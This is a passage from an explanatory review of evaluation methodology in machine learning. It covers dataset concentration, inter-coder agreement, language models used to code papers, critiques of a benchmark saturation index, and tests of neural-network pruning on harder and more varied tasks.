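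*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for how influence is distributed among the institutions that make language-model benchmarks. The study scored each benchmark by its citations and by its stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (a kind of bookmark), then divided the score among its authors' institutions. It obtained the affiliations by asking a language model where each author worked at the time, and did not merge different names for the same institution. Because the 0.89 describes institutions, it is not directly comparable with the earlier survey's 0.60. The closest figure in that survey is the coefficient for institutions, which had passed 0.80, with twelve institutions behind more than half of all dataset uses. *LAND* (2026), a survey of datasets for brain-inspired sensors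 and chips, applies the coefficient to a different quantity, the citations that dataset papers give one another.

### Coding rules and agreement

It is easy to find the name of a dataset in a paper, but harder to classify papers by criteria that require judgement, such as whether a paper contributes to fairness.

Ruder and colleagues took the standard NLP experiment to be one that uses English data and optimises only accuracy or a similar score. They then asked how often papers go beyond it by addressing more languages, fairness, efficiency, or interpretability (explaining why a model gives the answers it does). A paper counts as multilingual if it evaluates on at least three languages, or four if it is about translation, which already involves two. To count for efficiency, it has to analyse memory, speed or the amount of computation. In every category, a paper must report measurable results,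 so discussing the topic in the introduction isn't enough.

On these rules, 69.4% of the 461 papers evaluated only on English, and 38.8% used only accuracy or F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. Some 56.6% covered none of the four directions, and only 6.1% covered two or more. English was the only language in all 18 papers on sentiment analysis and in about nine out of ten on dialogue systems. Ruder and colleagues also read the 20 talks on efficient models at EMNLP 2021, another NLP conference. They found that 17 used only English and that many tested on GLUE, much like the pruning papers that included language tasks.

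These figures cover languages and measurements, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 79%. A paper could test ten different tasks in English and still count as narrow by this standard. The figures suggest that narrowness has several forms and that researchers who avoid one form tend to remain narrow in the others.

Ruder and colleagues report no measure of how consistently they applied their rules, and neither do Liu and colleagues in their appendix. The usual method is double coding. Two people classify the same papers independently, and the surveyors report how often they agree, after subtracting the agreement that would happen by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement, the kappa statistic is

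$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate chance agreement, $p_e$. Suppose two coders sort 100 papers into single-task and multi-task, each puts 79 in the first group, and they agree on 90 papers. Cohen's kappa assumes that a guessing coder would keep the 79–21 split, which makes $p_e$ about 0.67 and $\kappa$ about 0.70. The Brennan–Prediger version assumes that a guessing coder would choose each category equally often, which makes $p_e$ 0.5 and $\kappa$ 0.80. A reader therefore needs to know which version a survey used.

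Bean and colleagues had a second reviewer code 46 of their 445 papers. The mean Brennan–Prediger kappa across 30 questions was 0.524, which for a yes-or-no question means the two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. This is moderate agreement at best, even though the reviewers were experts whom the organisers had matched to papers in their own field. Small differences between the percentages in this survey are therefore weak evidence of real differences.

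The larger results hold even with that much disagreement, and several concern the assumptions behind a benchmark score. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used error bars or statistical tests to compare models. Error bars assume randomly drawn items, yet only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their items at random, and 7.0% chose all of them at random. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the makers used whatever data was easily available, and for another 27.0% they did so in part. Reuse is common here too, with 42.6% of benchmarks taking at least some items from earlier ones.

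Bean and colleagues give an example of how reuse can mislead. The problems in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are for students without calculators, so they use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A language model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers, which are harder for models. Of the papers surveyed, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

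### Language models as coders

Reading 445 papers took 29 experts, and the main machine-learning conferences now publish many thousands of papers a year, so recent surveys have used language models for much of the reading. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to extract, among other things, the datasets used in 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five conferences over eleven years, but it records whether researchers share what others would need to repeat their work, not which datasets they chose.

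At this scale sampling error almost disappears, but coding error does not. Suppose the true share of single-task papers is $p$, and a model recognises a fraction $r$ of the single-task papers and a fraction $s$ of the others. The share that it reports will be

$$q = rp + (1-s)(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 79% and the model is right 90% of the time on both kinds of paper, it will report 73.2%. With 56,800 papers, the standard error of that figure is about 0.2 points, so it would look extremely precise and be nearly six points too low. A surveyor who knows $r$ and $s$ can solve for the true share,

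$$p = \frac{q + s - 1}{r + s - 1},$$

but has to estimate both from papers that people have coded by hand. The size of that hand-coded set then limits the precision of the whole survey. With 61 papers, only about 13 would be multi-task papers, and an estimate of $s$ from 13 papers has a standard error of about eight points.

Surveys that use a model to classify papers check it in different ways. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* ran a trial before the full run, in which the model classified each of 400 papers five times. Because a model can be consistently wrong, the study separates the papers the model got right every time from those it got wrong every time. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which examines how researchers report the work of human annotators, used a model to code 1,603 papers and kept a separate 61 as a reference set. It found its papers by searching for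 34 keywords and does not claim that the sample represents the field.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) reviews 257 papers about problems with evaluation. People first summarised the papers and drew up categories, and language models then applied the categories. The automated annotations agreed exactly on 89.6% of the papers from ACL but on 69.2% of those from machine learning more broadly. The review calls this agreement rather than accuracy because two models can make the same mistake. The gap between the two figures also suggests that a model checked on one field's papers may be less reliable on another's.

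Bean and colleagues used their model only to discard irrelevant papers. On 50 hand-coded papers, it had an F1 score of 84%. F1 combines precision (the share of kept papers that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant papers that were kept) into one number, so it doesn't show either separately. If recall was also about 84%, the model discarded roughly 85 papers that should have been in the survey, without any expert seeing them.

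Xue and colleagues found that language models could not sort papers into topics reliably, partly because of hallucinations, so they used a statistical clustering method for that step. Their database contains 264 papers from the core machine-learning conferences in 2020 and 4,703 in 2021. The conferences did not grow that much in a year, so shares within each year are a better measure of a dataset's popularity than raw counts, though even the 2020 shares may be unreliable.

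### What a count leaves open

Even if 79% is exactly right for all research on sparse networks, it does not follow that any of the single-task papers is mistaken. If researchers test a pruned network on ImageNet and report that it kept its accuracy there, the test supports that claim, but not the broader conclusion that the method works for neural networks in general. The appendix to the sparse-network survey records what the papers tested but not what they concluded, so it cannot show which papers overgeneralize. A survey could show this by recording the scope of each claim alongside the scope of the test. In their checklist for pruning papers, Blalock and colleagues similarly ask researchers to limit their claims to the experiments they present.

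Counting the datasets and tasks that papers use also doesn't show whether wider tests would have changed their conclusions. A method that works on images may work just as well on text, in which case testing only on images was enough. Finding out requires running the wider tests, which Blalock and colleagues did on a small scale by pruning more than 800 networks under controlled conditions. They compared, among others, a method that removes the smallest weights layer by layer with one that ranks weights across the whole network and uses gradients, which estimate how much each weight matters to the output. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method consistently did better on one type of network and consistently worse on another, so two papers that each used only one of these networks would have recommended opposite methods. This is evidence that narrow tests can mislead, but it comes from changing the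 network while keeping the task and dataset the same.

A dataset's popularity also does not show that it is saturated for the purpose at hand. Liu and colleagues describe performance on these datasets as nearly saturated and point to ImageNet accuracies above 90%. Those scores belong to the best models of the time, whereas VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the most common networks in the pruning papers of the earlier survey, are much older and less accurate. Researchers can also make a pruning test as hard as they like, because removing more weights will eventually break any network. When Blalock and colleagues shrank a network to a sixteenth of its size with the gradient method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88% or 61% depending on the random seed, which left plenty of room to tell methods apart at that level of pruning. Saturation is a more serious problem at mild levels, where methods often change accuracy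 by much less than one percentage point and where, in the most common experiments, almost no papers reported a standard deviation.

### The case for sharing datasets

Koch and colleagues worry about research concentrating on a few datasets, but they also list several good reasons to test on the datasets that everyone else uses. Collecting and labelling a large dataset is expensive, and only a few institutions have access to some kinds of data, such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. When one of these institutions pays for a dataset and releases it, researchers with little money can take part. A shared dataset also lets researchers compare methods quickly by a single number, without waiting for peer review, which is slow and partly subjective. And a benchmark needs some concentrated attention before anyone can know whether it is any good.

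Cebrian and colleagues similarly argue that, as more organisations build language models, a few widely recognised benchmarks let outsiders compare them, but relying on these few makes it harder to move on from a benchmark once its leaderboard has saturated. In their simulation, a faster supply of new benchmarks made benchmark use less concentrated, but a rapid influx could temporarily make it harder to agree on which ones to use.

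In pruning research, nearly everyone tests on image classification, but few test in the same way. The 81 papers in the earlier survey used 49 datasets and 132 network designs in 195 combinations. The most popular combination, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one. For the same network on the same dataset, different papers reported 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion arithmetic operations. Blalock and colleagues had set out to learn which pruning methods work best and concluded that they could not tell from the literature.

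Ruder and colleagues also raise and reject an argument from experimental design, that researchers should keep using the same familiar setup so that only the new technique varies. They answer that a technique's effect may depend on the setup, so an improvement in one setup need not be an improvement in another. Ideally researchers would test each technique in many settings. If they can test only a few, Ruder and colleagues think it is better for the field that they pick relevant settings at random than that everyone picks the same one.

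This answer is right about the risk, and the reversal between two networks on CIFAR-10 is an example. But if every research group picked its own random setting, no two papers would be comparable, and Blalock and colleagues found the pruning literature already in that state. They ask for at least three combinations of dataset and network, including modern, large ones, and rule out MNIST. A paper could still meet this standard by testing three networks on ImageNet, which would cover only image classification. Shared tests make results comparable whatever tasks they include, so the need for comparability is no reason to restrict them to one task. If pruning researchers agreed on a fixed set of tests covering images, text and speech, they could compare methods and see whether results carry over from one task to another, though each paper would need more computing and more kinds of expertise.

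## Leaderboard records: when a benchmark has saturated

Researchers can compare methods on a shared test only while the scores differ by more than noise. Leaderboards list each model's score, usually with a date, so they are the natural place to check whether a benchmark can still tell the best models apart.

### A map of 3,765 benchmarks

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) made this check on a large scale in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They used Papers With Code, the same catalogue that Koch and colleagues used to measure concentration, and cleaned its records for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and NLP, covering 947 tasks. Nearly half the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, which is too few to show a trend.

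For the rest, they traced how the record score rose over time. They kept only the curves with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks (a benchmark with several metrics has several curves). A clustering algorithm then sorted the curves by shape:

| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
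| Long plateau, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The 35% of benchmarks in the middle row are not necessarily saturated. The analysis used the best result on record as the ceiling, so a curve that flattened at 60% accuracy could land in the same group as one that flattened at 99%. A plateau can mean saturation, where models have reached the benchmark's real ceiling, but Ott and colleagues name two other possible causes: nobody has found a better method yet, or researchers have lost interest. The 241 curves in the last row also show that a plateau can be misleading, since someone who had drawn the same map a few years earlier would probably have counted many of them as finished.

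The catalogue is also incomplete. To estimate how many records are missing, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random 365 of the citing papers and found 14 with a record score that belonged in the catalogue, which implies about 291 such papers in all. Papers With Code had records from 95 papers, or about a third. That estimate is based on 14 papers, so coverage could be anywhere from about 20% to 54%. Missing records could make a benchmark look flat when scores were still improving.

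The map is consistent with how quickly GLUE and SuperGLUE saturated. From 2019 on, many language benchmarks had no new records, or no new results at all, while image classification benchmarks still had new records in 2021. Nobody can extend the map from the same source because, according to Coursera, Papers With Code shut down in July 2025 and only its old data remain public.

### An index of saturation

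Ott and colleagues sorted benchmarks by the shape of their curves but gave no numerical test for saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues provide. They started with 190 benchmarks named in 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text benchmarks that appeared in at least five of these documents and had clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard. They then added others, partly to have enough multilingual and open-ended tests for comparison, bringing the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, and a second person reviewed every entry.

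The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in that gap. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores, as fractions, and the test has $n$ items, then

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

When the five models are tied, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, $S$ falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high if $S$ is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that. A benchmark is therefore "highly saturated" if the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

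Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 1,000 items. The standard error is $\sqrt{(0.0475 + 0.0651)/1{,}000^{0.5}} \approx 0.060$, or 6 percentage points. The 2-point gap gives $R = 0.34$ and $S = 0.89$, which is high saturation.

This is the usual standard error for two models tested on separate samples, except that the index divides by $\sqrt{n}$ where the usual formula divides by $n$. This treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had only 32. With $n$ restored, the same two scores give a standard error of 1.06 points, an $R$ of 1.88 and an $S$ of 0.03, which now indicates low saturation.

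Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that the index would not depend too strongly on test size. A larger standard error has some justification, because related test items make the usual one too small, and comparing the best of several models with the worst exaggerates their differences. If five equally good models made independent errors, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 1.6 standard errors by the usual formula. A gap of that size gives $S = 0.07$, so the index would typically indicate low saturation even though the models were equally good. With the square root and 1,000 items, the same gap gives 0.92.

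But the size of the correction is arbitrary. It multiplies the standard error by $n^{0.25}$, which is 5.6 for 1,000 items and 10 for 10,000, and there is no statistical reason for a bigger test to need a bigger correction. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that related questions tripled the standard error, whereas the index would multiply it by almost ten.

### Stable ranks, unstable levels

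To see how much these choices matter, Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with other settings and compared the results with the default:

| Change from the default | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that keep their bin |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| $n^0$: test size ignored | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| $n^1$: full test size | 0.92 | 18.3% |

They conclude, correctly, that the order of the benchmarks is stable, and also that most changes of bin are to a neighbouring bin. But the high correlations are less reassuring than they look, because if all 60 tests had the same number of items, changing the exponent would not change the ranking, however far the values of $S$ moved. The bins have fixed boundaries, so they show movement in $S$ that the ranking does not.

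The 23.3% of benchmarks that stayed at the same saturation level amount to 14 of 60, which is also the number with very high saturation under the default. Ignoring test size can only raise the index, so those 14 had to stay where they were, and every other benchmark must have moved up.

The study gives worked figures for five benchmarks, from which the index under the other two exponents follows:

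| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | $S$ with $n^0$ | $S$ with $n^{0.5}$ (default) | $S$ with $n^1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.99 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.98 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
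| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.97 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

If test size is ignored, all five benchmarks have very high saturation. With the full test size, MATH-500 drops three bins, from very high to low, and LiveCodeBench also drops three, from high to very low. These five are illustrations and may not be typical of the 60, but large jumps are common among them.

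The bins also fit poorly with the study's own test, which counts models as statistically alike when the gap between them is smaller than 1.96 standard errors. Any $S$ above about 0.02 meets that condition. On Humanity's Last Exam, which the study presents as a benchmark that still separates models well, the gap is 1.23 standard errors, so by this test its top five models were indistinguishable too. When the standard error is based on all 2,500 questions, the 11-point gap is 8.7 standard errors and the models are clearly different. The study also describes the 6.7-point gap on TruthfulQA as larger than the uncertainty, although the standard error it gives is 8.6 points.

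The index is therefore better for saying which of two benchmarks is more saturated than for saying how many are saturated.

### What the saturated benchmarks have in common

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) have high or very high saturation. This supports the general complaint that many tests in current use can no longer rank the leading models. The percentage depends on the exponent and applies only to these 60 benchmarks, which Akhtar and colleagues chose for their popularity with developers and for variety.

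Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. Of those under two years old, 42.9% are highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The trend is not statistically significant. If each age group has around twenty benchmarks, the 11.6-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points. The selection may also hide part of the effect, because developers probably stop reporting results on old benchmarks that every model passes, and those benchmarks could not enter the sample through those reports. The figure for young benchmarks is arguably more striking, because it means a benchmark can stop distinguishing the top models within two years.

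Test size is the other property most consistently associated with saturation. Benchmarks with more items have a lower index, but this is partly because the formula for the index includes test size. The same top scores of 95% and 93% give an $S$ of 0.97 on a test of 100 items and 0.70 on one of 10,000. The advice to build larger tests is sound, because they measure small differences more precisely, but the correlation is weak evidence for it.

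Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the index from all the recorded properties together. Age and test size again had the most consistent effects, and the model explained 88% of the variation in the index. That fit is suspiciously good, given how weakly most of the properties are related to the index on their own. A model with at least nine kinds of predictor, and interactions between some of them, can fit 60 data points closely without identifying the causes.

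Their most quoted finding will probably be that benchmarks with private test sets, whose answers outsiders cannot see, had similar levels of saturation to those with public ones. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list the protective effect of private test sets among the myths they have busted. However, the final version of the paper counts only four private benchmarks among the 60 (earlier versions counted eight). With so few, this comparison had almost no chance of detecting a protective effect. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, against 29 of the 56 public ones, a split that extreme would happen by chance about 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

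Private test sets are mainly meant to keep the answers out of training data, which makes a high score more believable. Even when they succeed at this, the benchmark will still saturate if models master the task without having seen the answers.

Several other expected differences failed to appear or had another explanation:

- Multiple-choice and other closed-ended benchmarks (28) were about as saturated as open-ended ones (31), and here the two groups were of similar age.
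- English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older, at 48.9 months on average compared with 32.9.
- Benchmarks with many citations were more saturated, but the relationship was no longer significant after an adjustment for age.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. The crowdsourced benchmarks are older on the whole, though, so age may still account for some of the difference.

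Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented flaws, such as contamination, wrong answers or ambiguous questions. These 40 were more saturated than the other 20 and, on average, about 20 months older. Flaws may let models score high without the ability being tested, or people may have had more time to find flaws in the older benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation on a flawed benchmark as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about models' abilities has been settled.

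### Clustering below the ceiling

The study defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically alike and their scores are near the ceiling, but its index measures only the first condition. Real ceilings are rarely known, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in, which the best model always reaches by definition.

A hard benchmark can therefore get a very high index if the leading models are stuck at similar scores. LiveBench has the highest index of the five worked examples, 0.99, even though its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. They say the two conditions are difficult to separate in practice, but the count of 29 includes both.

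For the same gap between scores, the formula gives a higher index in the middle of the scale than near the top, because sampling noise is greatest for scores near 50% and shrinks towards 100%. On a test of 1,000 items with a 2-point gap, $S$ is 0.98 if the scores are 51% and 49%, 0.89 if they are 95% and 93%, and 0.72 if they are 99% and 97%. This reflects the noise correctly, but it is odd for a measure of saturation to be highest for the benchmark with the most room left.

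Scores can keep rising after the index would class a benchmark as highly saturated. In the study's snapshot, the top five models on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. The formula gives an index of at least 0.8 for these scores, which counts as high saturation. By September 2026 the best reported scores were around 95.3%, more than seven points above the snapshot's highest. Akhtar and colleagues give a similar example in ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids, whose first version was stagnant until a new kind of model made a breakthrough.

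Faulty scoring can also cause a plateau. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, some automatic checks rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores.

One simple improvement is to report the top score next to the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) does this, using the study's public data on code, mathematics and question answering together with seven writing benchmarks. Readers can then distinguish a high index with a top score of 79% from one with a top score of 99%. Finding the true ceiling still requires someone to check the recorded answers.

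Even with a well-measured ceiling, the index could show only that a benchmark no longer helps people choose between the leading models. Other tests are needed to find the failures those models still have.

### Whose scores count

Other definitions give different answers because they are based on different models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analyses 39 models on 14 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as saturated when the best scores pass 90%. This rule is easy to apply, but scores of 91% and 98% are far apart on any test of reasonable size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in language-model evaluation, therefore warns that no single score threshold works for every benchmark.

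*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also measures the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period, which approaches zero as a benchmark saturates. *Benchmark^2* (2026) uses the spread across all the tested models. Its discriminability score is

$$D = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}} \sqrt{q},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $\bar{s}$ is their mean and $q$ is the share of pairs of models that differ by more than two percentage points. Values above 0.4 indicate good separation and values below 0.2 very little.

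In a hypothetical example, ten models take a test of 1,000 items. Five strong models score 95%, 94.5%, 94%, 93.5% and 93%, and five weak ones score 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The discriminability score is about 0.5, which is good, and the saturation index is 0.89, which is high. These values are consistent because the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones but cannot rank the strong ones.

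A benchmark is saturated only for a particular group of models, and a leaderboard covers only the models that people submitted. This matters when testing a method on models that are not the latest. MMLU can no longer rank the leading language models, but it may still show whether compression has damaged a small one. Similarly, CIFAR-10 may still show whether heavy pruning has damaged a network.

Leaderboards are often out of date, and different leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different settings. The standard error in the saturation index also assumes that the score is the share of answers that are right. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that it needs adjusting for scores such as pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds) or ratings by another model. Their sample includes benchmarks that commonly use these scores, such as HumanEval and Arena-Hard.

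They recommend that leaderboards publish confidence intervals and the spread of scores among the top models, and that benchmark makers decide in advance when to revise or retire their benchmarks. They particularly worry that regulators may write a fixed list of benchmarks into their rules and be unable to update it as fast as the benchmarks saturate.

Researchers can also retire a benchmark too early. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* argues that replacing a benchmark as soon as accuracy saturates neglects other things it could still measure, such as how reliably and efficiently an AI agent works. Its example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. The study found and corrected errors in the benchmark and added a set of unfamiliar tasks to see whether the agents' ability carried over.

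## Testing the same methods on harder and more varied tasks: the case of pruned networks

Several groups have tested pruning methods on tasks beyond image classification, which most pruning papers rely on. Pruning had a good reputation at the time. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues wrote in their 2021 review, *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, that sparse networks generalise as well as the original dense (unpruned) ones, if not better.

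### How pruning works

A neural network consists largely of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A pruning method chooses a mask with an entry $m_i$ of 0 or 1 for each of the $d$ weights, and replaces each weight $w_i$ with $m_i w_i$. The sparsity is then

$$s = 1-\frac{1}{d}\sum_i m_i.$$

To choose the mask, the method scores every weight and removes those with the lowest scores. Three common scores are

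$$|w_i|, \qquad |g_i w_i|, \qquad \frac{w_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

Magnitude pruning uses the first score and removes the smallest weights. Gradient-based methods use the second, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) with respect to the weight. Second-order methods use the third, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This score estimates the damage from removing a weight when the other weights are adjusted to compensate. For a large network, $H$ is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

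Methods also differ in when they prune. The simplest approach is to train the network, prune it once and train it again. Gradual magnitude pruning removes weights in small steps during training, so the network can recover accuracy between steps. Other methods prune before training, which would save the most computation if it worked well.

The lottery-ticket method trains the network, removes the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, resets the others to their values from before training, and repeats. After $k$ rounds the sparsity is $1-0.8^k$ (20%, 36%, 48.8%, 59% and so on). The name comes from the hypothesis that a dense network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone.

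A sparse network "matches" the dense one if it is about as accurate. Papers usually report the highest sparsity at which a method still produces a matching network.

### Two methods that did not scale

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) took two elaborate methods with excellent published results on small datasets and tested them on larger tasks. Variational dropout learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate during training, then removes the weights that tolerate the most. The other method, $l_0$ regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss for every weight that isn't zero. They compared both with gradual magnitude pruning and with removing weights at random, using a Transformer network to translate English into German and ResNet-50 to classify ImageNet photographs. They ran more than 4,000 experiments and put no limit on how much they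 tuned each method.

On translation, the two elaborate methods, variational dropout and $l_0$ regularisation, produced the best networks at low and moderate sparsity, and magnitude pruning produced the best at high sparsity. Variational dropout always did worse than $l_0$ regularisation, and from 80% sparsity it also did worse than magnitude pruning.

On ImageNet the order changed. Variational dropout was the best method at high sparsity, while $l_0$ regularisation failed. Across hundreds of runs, each $l_0$-regularised network either kept its full accuracy and had no zero weights, or became sparse and did about as well as random guessing.

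These results are direct evidence that testing on one task can be misleading. A researcher who saw only the translation results would have recommended $l_0$ regularisation for moderate pruning, while one who saw only the ImageNet results would have discarded it. Both tasks separated the methods clearly, so neither was saturated for this purpose.

The contrast with small datasets is less clear for $l_0$ regularisation. When Gale and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, the networks had zero-valued weights during training but none at test time. Settings that did produce zeros at test time reduced accuracy substantially. The original paper had measured the reduction during training, so measuring it at test time on CIFAR-10 would have exposed at least part of the problem.

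Gale and colleagues also repeated the lottery-ticket experiment at this scale. They could not train the pruned networks from scratch to the accuracy that ordinary pruning reached.

### The Sparsity May Cry benchmark

Liu and colleagues followed their survey of 100 papers with a much broader test. The Sparsity May Cry benchmark has four kinds of task and, by their count, ten datasets, all of which already existed:

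| Task | Data | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | CommonsenseQA, WinoGrande, RACE | RoBERTa-large |
| Arithmetic word problems | MAWPS, ASDiv-A, SVAMP | GTS, Graph2Tree |
| Predicting how well proteins withstand heat | HotProtein, Meltome Atlas | TAPE, ESM-1B, ESM-IF1 |
| Translation among several languages | OPUS | mBART |

The networks have about 90 million to 680 million weights. Most are pretrained, meaning they have already learned from a huge body of text or protein sequences. Researchers then fine-tune them, training them briefly on the task at hand.

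Liu and colleagues tested ten pruning methods, including lottery tickets, one-shot and gradual magnitude pruning, and SNIP, which uses gradients to prune before fine-tuning. Two of the ten removed weights at random. The team used the common, basic form of each method and pruned nearly every layer in most of the networks.

On image classification, lottery tickets can match the dense network at more than 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at more than 80% on ImageNet. On the commonsense tasks, several methods maintained performance at 20% sparsity, but none did at 36%. Performance fell most on CommonsenseQA, where the dense network got 77.3% right and every method had fallen to chance (20%, with five choices per question) by 59% sparsity. On WinoGrande and RACE, lottery tickets and gradual pruning lost only about 3 to 10% at that sparsity.

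On arithmetic, nearly all the sparse networks had stopped matching the dense network's performance by 48.8% sparsity. Magnitude pruning before training removed all the weights from some layers once sparsity passed 36%, which reduced accuracy to almost zero. Lottery tickets, the best method on commonsense reasoning, did worse than the simpler magnitude methods on arithmetic at high sparsity.

A fall from 77% to chance is far too large to be sampling error, so at least the main result is real. Liu and colleagues conclude that networks trained on harder tasks tolerate less pruning. Their best evidence is probably the translation experiment, because the network, the test and the number of training steps stayed the same. They fine-tuned mBART on two, five or ten languages and tested it on all ten. The best pruning methods stopped matching the unpruned network at 20% sparsity with two languages,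 48.8% with five and 59% with ten. "Difficulty" here means that the test included languages missing from the fine-tuning, so the result may be more about unfamiliar inputs than about hard tasks in general.

On the same large HotProtein dataset, the protein network ESM-1B lost accuracy at any sparsity above 20%, whereas magnitude pruning gave satisfactory results on TAPE, an older and smaller network, up to nearly 59%. How far a network can be pruned therefore depends on the network or its training as well as on the task.

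### Does pruning fail at 5%?

The paper's most striking claim is that pruning methods seem to fail "sometimes at significantly trivial sparsity e.g., 5%". It comes from an experiment on one network, ESM-1B, with one method, one-shot magnitude pruning. The network had to classify proteins as coming from organisms that live in hot or cold conditions. Liu and colleagues removed 5% of the weights from different parts of it:

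| Layers pruned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.68% |
| Query and key | 93.62% |
| Query and value | 93.62% |
| Key and value | 92.55% |
| Query, key and value | 92.55% |
| All of these, plus output and feed-forward | 92.19% |

To judge whether a drop of 2.49 points is meaningful, we need to know the number of proteins in the test, which Liu and colleagues do not give. The data come from *HotProtein* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023), which lists 1,026 "hot" and 939 "cold" proteins in this subset. Chen, Gong and colleagues evaluated in ten folds, which would put about 196 proteins in each test, but they don't state the size of a split either.

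The test set may have contained 94 proteins, because all the accuracies except the last are 1.06 or 1.07 points apart, which is about one protein in 94. If so, the dense network got 89 right, and the others, apart from the last, got 88 or 87. A test set of 188 proteins would also fit, with steps of two proteins, but 196 would not. The last accuracy, 92.19%, fits neither 94 nor 188. It equals 59 out of 64, so it may be a misprint or come from a different number of proteins.

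With 94 proteins, the drop amounts to two or three extra errors. The standard error of the difference, treating the two scores as separate samples, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9468 \times 0.0532 + 0.9219 \times 0.0781}{94}} \approx 0.036,$$

or 3.6 points, which is more than the drop itself. With 196 proteins it is 2.5 points, about the same as the drop.

A paired comparison could be more sensitive. The most favourable case for the claim is that pruning caused $k$ new errors and corrected none. If the pruned and dense networks were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would be $2 \times 0.5^k$. That is 25% for three new errors and 6.25% for five, and a drop of 2.49 points on a test of 196 items is roughly five errors. Both probabilities are above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

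All five pruned versions did worse than the dense network, but the five comparisons aren't independent. They use the same test proteins and the same dense network, so a few lucky predictions from the dense network would make all five pruned versions look bad. Chen and colleagues got an average of 91.19% from an unpruned ESM-1B by training only its final layer, and 88.75% by fine-tuning all of it. Every pruned version in the table scored higher than that. The training set-ups differ, so this doesn't prove that pruning was harmless, but it suggests that the choice of split and training settings can matter as much as 5% pruning.

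The drop at 5% sparsity is therefore within sampling error. A small real loss is still possible, but calling it a failure is an exaggeration. The evidence for failure between 20% and 60% sparsity is much stronger, and the remaining dispute is about its cause.

### Better recipes

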